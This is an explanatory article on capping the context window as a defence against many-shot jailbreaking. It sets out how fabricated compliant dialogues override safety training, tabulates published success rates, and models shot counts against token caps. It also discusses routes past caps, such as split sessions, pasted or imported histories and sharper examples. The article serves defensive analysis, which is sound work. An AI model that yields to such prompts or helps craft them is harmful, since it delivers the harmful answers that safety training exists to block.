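# Limiting the context window as a defence against long-prompt attacks, and what it costs in capability

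## What a context window is and why long prompts became a security problem

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by predicting what should come next after the text it has been given. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can work from at once. In early 2023 a typical window held about one long essay. The leading models of late 2026 can take in roughly 1,500 pages, and much of what people use them for (reading contracts, repairing large programs, working for hours on one task) depends on that capacity. Attackers can use it too. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, showed that a very long prompt (the text someone sends to a model) could draw out answers that the model refused to give when the prompt was short. The bluntest defence is to limit the size of the context window.

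### Tokens, windows and system prompts

Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. "Cat" is one token, and a long word breaks into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 English words for every 100 tokens, so any conversion from tokens to pages is rough.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Someone who pastes in a 300-page manual and asks about page 2 gets a good answer only if page 2 is inside the window. The window is for the material at hand, while what the model learned in training stays available whatever the window's size. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, compares the window to working memory. Nearly everything in a request takes up space in it: the conversation so far, documents and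 images, tool descriptions, tool results, and the answer the model is writing.

The system prompt also takes up space. It contains the instructions that an operator, the business or developer running the product, places before the user's text. A bookshop might use it to tell its AI assistant to discuss only books, orders and deliveries.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and shots

The first and longest stage of training teaches a model to continue text of any kind, including unpleasant text. Developers then train it further on conversations by showing it good answers and rewarding the better of its own answers. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. A safety-trained model asked for a cruel message to send to a classmate will normally decline. The training makes the cruel answer unlikely but doesn't remove the model's ability to write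 it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. In a mild example, a model refuses to write a cruel message but writes it once the user says it is a line for the villain in a school play.

Models also learn from the prompt itself. A model shown the pairs "France, euro" and "Japan, yen", then the single word "India", will most likely answer "rupee", although nobody told it that the task was to name currencies. In this process, called in-context learning, the model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Each example is called a shot, so the currency prompt has two. For an unusual task, such as sorting letters by a company's private scheme, a user can supply dozens or hundreds of shots instead of training the model further, as long as they fit in the context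 window.

### From 4,000 tokens to a million

At the start of 2023, a context window of about 4,000 tokens was normal. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post that announced the attack, reported that by April 2024 some models had windows of a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. The full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, put the upper end at 10 million tokens, but nobody was selling a window of that size. The largest on offer in May 2024 was 2 million tokens, in a private preview of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Appetizer Mobile (2024) put this at about 1.4 million words or 22 hours of audio.

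Growth then stopped among the leading models, and the usual window settled at half the size of that preview. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same month, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. These figures come from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, and match those OpenAI published for the previous version in *GPT-6 Astra*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. Writing for the Chinese trade press, 杨 (2026) added in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* that the input, the model's reasoning and its answer all share that window.

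The size of a context window is partly a product decision. Developers who connect their own software to Claude Fable 5 through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests, get the full million tokens. People who chat with the same model on a paid plan get 500,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Any rule that makes a model read less than it could is a context limit, so such limits are already common, but one chosen for security would have to be far lower.

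### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to override a model's safety training without changing its weights. The attacker fills the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges, or shots, in which an assistant readily complies with harmful requests, then asks the real question. The model still refuses after a handful of shots, but after hundreds it follows the pattern in the prompt instead of its safety training and answers.

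The measurements that led people to propose a limit are old and come from 2023 models. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with requests involving violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and regulated goods such as drugs. The attack never worked with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens, about seventeen times the normal window of early 2023, and the share of harmful answers was still rising at that length. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $8 per million input tokens, such a prompt costs about 56 cents, so expense is no barrier. The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, and found that around 128 shots were enough to make all of them give the answers the attacker wanted. The attack improved with more shots along the same kind of regular curve as harmless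 in-context learning, which suggests that the two may share a mechanism.

### The first rejection of a limit

Anthropic wrote in April 2024 that limiting the length of the context window would be the "simplest way to entirely prevent many-shot jailbreaking", but it preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs. Anil and colleagues also write that constraining the context length "impacts model usefulness, and so is undesirable". Neither statement includes a measurement of the usefulness lost or a length at which the attack would stop working. Perhaps the loss seemed too obvious to need measuring, because windows had recently grown several hundredfold.

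The paper contains a better argument for limiting the context window than the one it dismisses. Further safety training did not stop the attack in these experiments, but it did raise the number of shots an attacker needed. If training raises that number beyond what the window can hold, the attack no longer fits. Anil and colleagues grant that this might work for models with a bounded context, but they doubt that it would last, because an attacker who combines many-shot jailbreaking with another known technique can succeed with a much shorter prompt.

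### The argument for a limit, in five premises

Written out in full, the case for a context limit rests on these claims:

1. Attacks grow stronger as prompts grow longer.
2. Prompts short enough to pass under the limit are safe enough.
3. Someone is in a position to enforce the limit.
4. The capability lost is tolerable.
5. No cheaper defence does as well.

A context limit improves safety only if length helps attackers. The 2024 results show that it does for one family of attacks on one generation of models, but they don't show why. The number of tokens might itself weaken refusals, or a long prompt might simply have space for more bad examples. If the examples do the damage, a 70,000-token contract is harmless, and a cap that blocks it excludes a useful prompt without improving safety. A limit also has no effect on the many jailbreaks that fit in a sentence or two, like the school play.

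Anil and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training copes with the short version of the attack and fails in long windows, which gives some support to the claim that short prompts are safe enough. Their other results weaken that claim. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer shots than smaller ones, so a length that is safe today may not be safe for a more capable successor. The attack also depends on the number of shots, and many short shots can fit within a token limit. Around 128 yes/no examples were enough to make several models agree with a psychopath's opinions, including Llama 2, which had a window of only 4,096 tokens. That is a mild harm compared with giving instructions for a weapon, and examples with longer answers use more tokens. Still, even in the paper that introduced many-shot jailbreaking, a window of early-2023 size did not "entirely prevent" the attack.

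How well a limit works depends on where it is applied. A cap on the user's message alone still lets long text into the window through earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents, and tool results. The standard form of the 2024 attack needed the API, because chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history, so a limit on the chat service alone would not have stopped it. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot impose a limit after release, because whoever runs the model decides how much text it processes.

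How much lost capability is tolerable depends on the job. The bookshop's assistant could probably manage with a few thousand tokens, while a lawyer comparing two long contracts could not. Even for large jobs, the loss is hard to guess. 杨 reports that Google's Chrome team used Gemini 4 Argon to restructure tens of millions of lines of code in weeks instead of months. That much code cannot fit into a million tokens, so the model must have worked through it in portions, and smaller portions might have been enough. The last part of a long window may also be less useful than the first. Anthropic warns developers of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. Both points favour a limit of some size, but neither shows how low it could be.

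A context limit works only if some number of tokens is too few for an attacker but enough for users, and this is the weakest part of the argument for limits. Such a number may not exist. A lower limit is more likely to keep out attacks, but also more likely to exclude prompts that users need. More capable models could shrink the range of workable limits from both ends, if they learn from fewer bad examples and their users give them longer tasks. That range may be wide enough for a product with a narrow purpose, which is a reason to judge limits product by product.

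Limiting the context window is justified only if it stops attacks that other defences miss, or stops the same attacks with smaller overall drawbacks for users. When Anthropic decided against a limit, it had already reported a technique that alters the prompt before the model reads it. In one test, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% with the window left at full length. This kind of defence has drawbacks too, such as using extra computing or spoiling harmless requests, and an attacker may find a way past it.

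## The different ways to limit what a model reads

A context limit can be set during training, if the developer trains the model to handle only short texts, or applied to each request. The methods remove different text, so a prompt that one blocks can get through another. A security limit would reuse several methods that developers devised when context windows were small. Google's guide to long inputs lists dropping old messages, summarising them and filtering prompts among these methods, but now advises developers to start by giving the model everything.

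### Limits that refuse

A developer can give a model a smaller window by training it to handle texts only up to a certain length, such as Llama 2's 4,096 tokens. Beyond that length the output becomes unreliable, so the software around the model has to refuse longer text or cut it, and users notice a refusal more readily than a cut. The trained window is the only limit that still applies after someone downloads the model's weights, though others can lengthen it with further training, as they did with Llama 2.

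An input cap refuses or cuts any input above a set number of tokens, even though the model could read more. Either the provider (the company that runs the model) or the operator of a product can set one. If the cap refuses an input, the whole request is rejected and the user gets an error. Anthropic's API already returns the message "prompt is too long" when the input exceeds the model's window, and a security cap could return the same message at a lower number. In the Claude app, the error suggests attaching fewer or smaller files or starting a new conversation, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*. If the cap cuts the input instead, the user may get no warning. A cap can count only the newest message or the whole request, including the conversation so far.

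A turn cap ends a conversation after a set number of exchanges, each a user's message and the model's reply. The operator sets the cap, as Microsoft did for its Bing chatbot in 2023. The user loses the whole conversation at once and will almost certainly notice. A turn cap doesn't limit the length of messages, so one enormous message uses only a single turn.

### Limits that shorten

Truncation drops part of the text so that the rest fits. Cutting from the start removes the oldest messages. Cutting from the middle keeps the opening, where the system prompt usually sits, and the latest messages. Cutting from the end suits a long document whose first pages matter most, but not a chat, where it would remove the newest message. In a many-shot prompt, cutting from the start removes examples and leaves the real request in place.

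The developer building on an API often decides whether to truncate. OpenAI's truncation setting is off by default, so an over-long request fails with an error. If the developer turns it on, the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation according to OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, but from the middle according to OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, the equivalent page for Java. Truncation may also start sooner than either page suggests. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that anything over about 75,000 tokens was cut to about 72,000 on several models with far larger windows. People using the finished product can't see the truncation and notice only that the assistant has forgotten something.

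Compaction replaces earlier text with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, when the API detects that the input has passed a threshold, the model writes a summary of the conversation, and the API drops everything before the summary and continues from there. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can choose the threshold, or request a summary at any time and keep the latest turns word for word. The conversation loses whatever the summary leaves out, which could include a safety rule.

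OpenAI's version instead returns "a list of all user messages, followed by a single compaction item", according to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, so an attacker's own messages would survive intact. OpenAI also encrypts the summary, so a developer can't check what it includes.

Compaction has a basic flaw as a defence against long prompts, because the model must read the full text to summarise it. A long attack therefore reaches the model at least once, and may shape the summary too. The model may also be able to see the original text again after compaction. The Claude app, for example, automatically summarises long conversations for many paying users, but keeps the full history so that Claude can still refer to it.

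A product can also set separate token limits for the user's text, tool output and retrieved documents. The operator or the software maker sets these limits, and users rarely see them. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a partial version, which clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model and can leave the rest of the conversation alone. An unofficial guide by brewpirate gives figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After compaction, the tool restores up to five recent files at 5,000 tokens each, 25,000 tokens of saved instructions called skills, and 25,000 tokens describing connected tools. If those figures are right, the restored text alone can reach 75,000 tokens, more than the longest many-shot prompts of 2024. Lynch (2026), in *Google Gemini AI gets a token saving update that anyone can appreciate*, describes a similar control that Google has added for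 files, called "File Slicing Controls", which points Gemini's agents to the important parts of a file.

### Advertised, delivered and effective windows

The advertised window is the figure a company gives for its model. The delivered window is the amount of text a particular product passes to that model, which can be much smaller. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a window of 1 million tokens through Anthropic's own API but only 200,000 through Microsoft Foundry, which sells access to the same model. ChatGPT's everyday models had a 27,000-token window on the free plan in September 2026, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)*, while OpenAI's API accepted 1,050,000 tokens for its leading models.

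Effective context is the length up to which a model performs reliably. It is often shorter than the length the model can accept, so a model can receive every word of a long text and still make mistakes about it.

It is hard to tell these methods apart from the outside, as complaints about Gemini in 2026 show. Google's help page for the Gemini app lists a context window of 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest plan and 1 million on the two more expensive ones. Some users said they were getting far less than 1 million. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* reported one user's claim that the app could take in a huge file with the first message, but then remembered only about 16,000 tokens of conversation, or 25 to 30 messages. *1M Token Context?*, a post on Google's developer forum, said that Gemini began forgetting at 150,000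 to 200,000 tokens.

Those estimates differ by a factor of about ten, and neither comes from a controlled test. According to the forum post, the model could still quote early messages after 500,000 tokens in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. If a model can quote early messages in one product but not in another, the most likely explanation is that the second product cuts or summarises the conversation, which would make its delivered window small.

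Another post on the same forum, *Gemini 3.1 pro context window not realistic*, reports a different experience. Its author saw errors multiply past 200,000 tokens and found the model close to useless after 500,000 or 600,000. By 800,000 or 900,000, most answers were invented material drawn from earlier messages. The old text was evidently still reaching the model, so this looks like a limit on effective context. The two posts may not conflict, since quoting an early phrase is easier than working with everything said since.

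Android Authority asked Google about the gap, but its article includes no answer. In July 2026 Josh Woodward, a Google vice-president who works on the Gemini app, responded to users' ten most common requests. The chat window was not among those listed in Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026), and Google doesn't appear to have explained the gap since. Its help page warns that answers may overlook some content once a user exceeds the window. The app can also show a notice that uploaded files "may be too large for the best results", according to Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*. Neither page describes a warning for a conversation that has gone on too long.

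For security, the delivered window matters most, because it determines how much of an attacker's text the model reads. An attack that works through an API may fail in an app that drops most of the prompt. But if the 16,000-token claim is accurate, Gemini's chat limit is an odd defence, because it shortens ordinary conversations and still admits a huge first message.

### Four test cases

Four cases show what each limit would catch:

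- Someone sends a single message of 70,000 tokens through an API, as in the many-shot attack.
- A user leads the model towards a harmful request over forty exchanges of about 600 tokens each, of which the user writes 100. The total is 24,000 tokens.
- An agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools, opens a 100,000-token file written by a stranger, who may have hidden instructions in it.
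- A user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and asks each one in a new session.

For illustration, the table uses a token limit of 16,000 and a turn cap of 20 exchanges. Where user text and tool output have separate limits, these are 16,000 tokens for user text and 5,000 for tool output.

| Limit | One 70,000-token message | Forty exchanges | Stranger's long file | Request split over sessions |
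|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller trained window | Refused or cut | Full during exchange 27 | Refused or cut | No effect |
| Input cap on the whole request | Refused | Refused from exchange 28 | Refused, unless the agent reads it in parts | No effect |
| Input cap on the newest message | Refused | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Turn cap | No effect | Ends after exchange 20 | No effect | No effect |
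| Truncation from the start | Loses examples, keeps the request | Loses the earliest exchanges | Can lose the user's instructions before the file | No effect |
| Truncation from the middle | Loses examples, keeps the request | Loses exchanges after the opening | Loses the middle of the file | No effect |
| Truncation from the end | Loses the request | Loses the newest message | Keeps only the start of the file | No effect |
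| Compaction | Model reads it all, then summarises | Early exchanges become a summary | Model reads it all, then summarises | No effect |
| Allowances by source | Refused or cut | No effect, as the user writes only 4,000 tokens | Cut to 5,000 tokens | No effect |

A cap on the whole request visibly affects three of the four cases. The trained window affects the same three, but nobody can adjust it for a customer who needs more. A cap on the newest message is probably the easiest to build, but it affects only the first case.

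A limit can affect an attack without stopping it. A hidden instruction can be one sentence long, so cutting the stranger's file to 5,000 tokens helps only if the cut removes that sentence. An agent can also read the file in twenty portions of 5,000 tokens, which accumulate in the context unless the software clears the old ones. None of the limits stops the split request, because each session is short and the attacker can combine the answers outside the model.

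The first column also depends on who controls the settings. On today's APIs, the developer sending a request chooses whether to use truncation, compaction or the clearing of tool results, so an attacker with API access can leave them all off. Only a limit that the provider imposes on its own servers would reliably catch the 70,000-token message.

### What enforcement requires

To cap the whole request, a provider has to count everything in the window, from the system prompt to tool results. Anthropic offers a tool that estimates the count before a developer sends a request, but some text enters afterwards. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer exceeded the window while sending very little text and suspected that a file search or the stored history had filled it. Limits on file size are not enough either. Google lets Gemini users upload files of up to 100 megabytes, which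 in plain English text is around 25 million tokens, or 25 times the largest window the app offers.

Text can also outlast the session in which it first appeared. Chatbots now carry details from earlier conversations into new ones (Grush, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*), and users can edit what Gemini remembers about them (Campbell, 2026, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). Developers can attach a stored conversation to a new request (OpenAI, *Conversation state*). Agents may even save text because a limit is about to remove it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, starts compaction by default when the window is 90% full, but first warns any model with a memory tool to save content there (UK AISI, *Compaction*).

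A cap on the whole request can cover saved memory by counting it whenever it re-enters the context window. Restarted sessions are harder to limit because the turn count resets each time, so the provider would have to keep a running total for each person. OpenAI already lets developers attach a stable identifier to requests for safety monitoring, which could in principle link one person's sessions. But an attacker can avoid the limit by opening a second account, and a frequent customer would reach it through ordinary use.

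The last difficulty is telling genuine earlier turns from dialogue supplied by the user. Programs using an API commonly send the whole conversation back with each new message, so whoever writes the program can also write the history. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Cancel a response*, messages labelled as the assistant's are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". In 2024, chat apps gave users no way to insert such a history. Gemini now imports conversations from other AI apps as ZIP files, as Google's *ICYMI* (2026) explains, and users can edit a file before they upload it. How much an attacker gains would depend on whether Gemini treats the imported text as earlier turns or as a document.

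A provider could check who wrote the earlier turns in a conversation. Anthropic already uses cryptographic signatures to verify the blocks of reasoning that developers send back to Claude, and it could sign ordinary replies in the same way. A provider could also accept earlier turns only from its own stored copy. Both methods would cause trouble for honest developers who write sample answers to teach a model a format, move conversations between companies, or ask the provider to store nothing for privacy reasons.

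Neither check would catch a dialogue pasted inside a single message. Software could search for the labels that mark each speaker, but in Anthropic's 2024 experiments the attack still worked, and seemed to work better, when the prompt used unusual labels. A filter for any dialogue would also flag interviews, play scripts and customer-service logs. A token cap doesn't need to detect dialogue, but it applies to all text equally, so it also restricts long contracts.

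## Why more examples make the attack stronger

A token cap protects a model from many-shot jailbreaking only if the attack needs more examples than the cap allows. Anthropic's 2024 experiments are still the most detailed measurements of how the attack strengthens as examples are added. Anil and colleagues used them to derive a simple formula that anyone can use to estimate how much a given cap would weaken an attacker. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the attack strengthens, which the published results leave uncertain for the most harmful requests.

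### What the 2024 experiments measured

Anil and colleagues used three sets of questions. The most serious set contained harmful requests in four categories, written by a model and partly checked by hand. The personality set contained the yes/no questions on traits such as psychopathy. The insult set contained 568 ordinary questions, on subjects like cooking or buying a guitar, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with abuse. For the harmful requests, Claude 2.0 was both the target and the judge of whether an answer was a refusal. Its judgments agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

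The table gives the share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

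Anil and colleagues report that the attack succeeds consistently at 256 shots. This must mean some success in every category, because Claude 2.0 still refused most of the violent requests at 205 shots. They saw no plateau, although the success rate in the discrimination category rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 shots.

Milder behaviour took fewer examples to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, the rate of harmful answers came close to 100% for Claude 2.0 and all four models from other companies. Google's models weren't included because the probabilities the team needed weren't available. The paper tested the four other companies' models only on these questions, so it doesn't show how GPT-4, for example, would have responded to the more dangerous requests.

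The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request was about deception, examples of discrimination alone didn't work, but a mixture from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. In most of the other categories, mismatched examples were less effective than matching ones, but adding more of them still strengthened the attack.

The results have no error bars, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly because the data and code are private. However, a separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best of the other attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model.

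### The power law

Success rates are not very informative when an attack rarely works. If a model's chance of complying rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model still refuses almost every time. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which shows how unlikely the model is to give a particular answer. It is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability with the minus sign removed. A probability of 1% gives 4.6, 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

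The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell along a curve called a power law:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots.
- C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the negative log-likelihood after one shot, so a more resistant model has a higher C.
- α (alpha) is the speed at which the model learns from the examples. Each doubling of n divides the part of the curve above K by 2^α.
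- K is the floor, which the curve approaches but never reaches, however many shots the attacker adds.

The formula also gives the number of shots an attacker needs. Let τ (tau) be the negative log-likelihood at which the attack counts as successful. Setting the curve equal to τ and solving for n gives:

C · n^(−α) + K = τ

n^α = C / (τ − K)

n* = (C / (τ − K))^(1/α)

A context cap that admits fewer than n* shots keeps the attack from reaching the threshold. If τ is at or below K, no number of shots is enough. Raising K to at least τ would therefore be an ideal defence, but the safety training that Anil and colleagues tested mainly raised C and left K and α roughly unchanged.

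### What a cap takes away from the attacker

The following illustrative example assumes 270 tokens per shot (roughly 70,000 tokens divided by 256 shots), K = 0 and α = 0.3. It also assumes C = 2, which means the model gives the harmful answer a probability of about 14% after one shot.

| Cap in tokens | Shots that fit | Attacker's best NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 14 | 0.91 | 40% |
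| 16,000 | 59 | 0.59 | 56% |
| 32,000 | 118 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 200,000 | 740 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,703 | 0.17 | 84% |

Halving the cap from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens raises the attacker's best negative log-likelihood by 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. The probability of the harmful answer falls by only six percentage points, and honest users lose half of their context window.

An attacker can recover that loss by improving the examples. A variant of the attack that lowers C by 20% needs about 48% as many shots (0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48), which cancels the halving. Such improvements are realistic, since combining many-shot jailbreaking with another published technique raised the success rate at every length Anil and colleagues tested, and the best combinations reached about 40% on HarmBench.

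The choice of τ matters just as much. With these numbers, an attacker who wants a 50% chance of the harmful answer needs 35 shots, or about 9,500 tokens, which fits easily under a cap of 32,000 tokens. A 90% chance takes about 18,000 shots, or nearly 5 million tokens. That is more than any leading model accepts, so the cap isn't needed to stop an attacker who wants those odds.

The value of α decides how the contest between caps and better attacks turns out:

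| α | Rise in NLL when the cap is halved | Shots needed if C falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 11% of the original number |
| 0.3 | 23% | 48% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

A cap greatly weakens the attack when the curve is steep, and small improvements to the attack recover little of what was lost. If the curve is shallow, a 20% improvement to the attack helps the attacker as much as a ninefold increase in the cap.

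The published curves for the harmful requests look shallow. The graph's scale runs only from about 400 to 560 while the number of shots goes from 1 to 64, so if K is zero, α can't be much more than 0.1. But K is probably far above zero for these requests. Their answers run to several sentences, and a model willing to comply could word its answer in countless ways, so it never gives a high probability to one exact wording. With a large K, the part of the curve above the floor could be much steeper than it looks. The curves for the yes/no personality questions, where wording isn't an issue, are clearly steeper and are plotted on a graph that spans several powers of ten.

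Judging by success rates, caps work better than the formula alone would suggest. Going from 64 shots to 32 cut Claude 2.0's harmful answers by half or more in every category, and going from 128 to 64 cut them by about a fifth to just over half. Evidently, a small change in the probability of one exact answer can accompany a large change in how often the model complies at all. Success rates are therefore the better guide for a provider choosing a cap, while the formula is more useful for judging how quickly an improved attack could undo the benefit.

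### Larger models may need fewer examples

Anil and colleagues attacked models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger ones tended to have a higher α, so they needed fewer shots. In the illustrative example, raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the shots needed to reach the 62% level from 118 to 36. The provider would have to lower its cap from 32,000 tokens to under 10,000 to keep the same protection.

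Anthropic's explanation is that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, "at least on some tasks". The qualification matters because larger models didn't seem to learn faster on two harmless tests, one of factual accuracy and one of school mathematics. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fitted curves to an older family of models' results on these tests. A formula with the same learning speed for every model size matched the data well, with larger models starting from a better position. The same formula didn't fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

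A newer model usually differs in safety training as well as size, and the different training can raise C by enough to outweigh faster learning. The 2024 results are a reason to retest a cap for each new model, but they don't show that every new model will need a lower one.

### Other curves fit the data too

The power law is a description of the measurements, and other formulas describe them about as well. Anil and colleagues found that a modified version was more accurate for small numbers of shots:

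NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

This bounded power law is nearly flat until n approaches n_c, a number of shots that depends on the model and the task. The first few examples therefore strengthen the attack very little, and a context limit that kept attackers well below n_c would work better than the simple formula predicts.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared both of these formulas with two others on seven Llama and Gemma models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They filled each model's context window with examples, including harmful ones, and fitted all four formulas to the results. The average errors were almost the same, between 0.160 and 0.168 on the paper's scale, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

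One of the four curves comes from a different explanation of the attack. On this view, the model starts with a belief about what kind of text it is reading, and updates the belief after each example according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Safety training makes "an assistant that complies with harmful requests" an unlikely starting belief. Each harmful example makes it more likely:

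odds after n shots = starting odds × r^n

Here r is the factor by which each example multiplies the odds the model assigns to playing a compliant assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting odds are one in a million and r is 1.1. After 100 examples, the probability is still only about 1%. It reaches 50% at 145 examples and 99% at about 193.

If the attack has a sharp threshold like this, a cap could be very effective. In this example, 100 shots of 270 tokens take up 27,000 tokens and are nearly harmless, while 193 shots take up about 52,000 and almost always succeed. The power law has no such threshold. The attack's success rates against Claude 2.0 rose gradually between 16 and 205 shots, which looks more like a power law. But an average over many requests would also rise gradually if each request had a sharp threshold at a different number of shots.

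The two formulas also give different results for combining a cap with better safety training. Under the power law with α = 0.3 and K = 0, training that doubles C multiplies the number of shots an attacker needs by ten, which could easily be more than a cap allows. In the Bayesian example, making the starting odds ten times longer adds only 24 shots.

Arora and colleagues found some support for the Bayesian account by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. According to the fitted curve, that training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In tests on very small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve best predicted the remaining results from the first 5%. Such predictions would help a provider choose a cap, because it could estimate the danger of long prompts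 by testing short ones. But Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models use Bayesian reasoning, because the other curves fit equally well.

### Do examples act like temporary training?

Anil and colleagues suggest one reason the attack grows stronger with more examples, using a simplified model of in-context learning in which one component averages information from all the examples. The average becomes less noisy as examples are added, and in this simplified model the success rate approaches its final level along a power law with α = 1. The slopes they measured vary with the task and the size of the language model, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

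Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose that harmful examples in a prompt act like temporary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. An attacker who could fine-tune a model on harmful answers would gradually weaken its refusals. According to Chen and colleagues, putting the same answers in the prompt has a similar effect while the prompt is in use, without changing the stored weights.

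Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from the activations of two small 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers first recorded them for ordinary and harmful requests, and found a two-dimensional map on which the two kinds formed separate groups. They then placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a harmful request and tracked where the request landed on the map. With one example, it was among the harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. As the number of examples grew, it moved steadily across the map, and with 16 it was on the harmless side.

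The theory starts from what fine-tuning would do. Each harmful example would push the weights a small step in the direction that makes its harmful answer more likely, and the new weights would produce different activations for the final request. Chen and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which treats this change as a straight line and ignores any curvature:

shift in activations ≈ −(η/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

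N is the number of examples, η (eta) is the step size, and each g is the effect of one example on the activations for the final request. The straight-line assumption is reasonable if the steps are small.

Chen and colleagues write that this "elegantly proves" that examples in the prompt move the activations in the same direction as fine-tuning. But the formula gives the effect of a small training step, and the claim that reading examples amounts to such a step comes from earlier work on how models learn in context. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and compare its activations with those produced by the prompt.

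The formula also doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger. It divides the total effect by the number of examples, N, which gives an average. If all the examples push in a similar direction with similar force, the average is about the same for 256 examples as for one. The shift would grow only if the step size η grew with the number of examples, and nothing in the derivation shows that it does. The theory therefore doesn't predict the steady drift observed on the map.

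The straight-line assumption is an approximation that holds only for small changes, and a successful attack makes a large one by moving a request from the refused group to the accepted group. The assumption also implies that the order of the examples doesn't matter, but order had a large effect when Chen and colleagues added one example of a refusal as a defence. The attack's success rate on Llama fell to 4.2% when the refusal was at the end of the prompt, but only to 58.0% when it was at the start. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the approximation doesn't capture every detail of how models work.

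The fine-tuning account would be most useful for setting a context limit if it could show how much each additional example adds to the attack's strength, but at present it can't. It does plausibly explain why a long contract is less dangerous than an equally long list of harmful answers, since the contract contains nothing that would train a model to comply.

### Results on newer models

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack with up to 256 shots, and its success rate did not always rise with the number of shots. On Llama 3.1 8B it peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots, but on Qwen2.5 7B it rose from 22.0% with 32 shots to 39.5% with 256. Some caution is warranted because the paper's main table lists both 63.5% and 39.5% as results for 32 shots.

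Larger models resisted the attack better. With 256 shots, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 12.1% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 (late 2024). Claude 2.0 had given harmful answers to between 39% and 73% of requests with 205 shots. The requests and judges differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but these results don't support a simple rule that bigger models are easier to attack.

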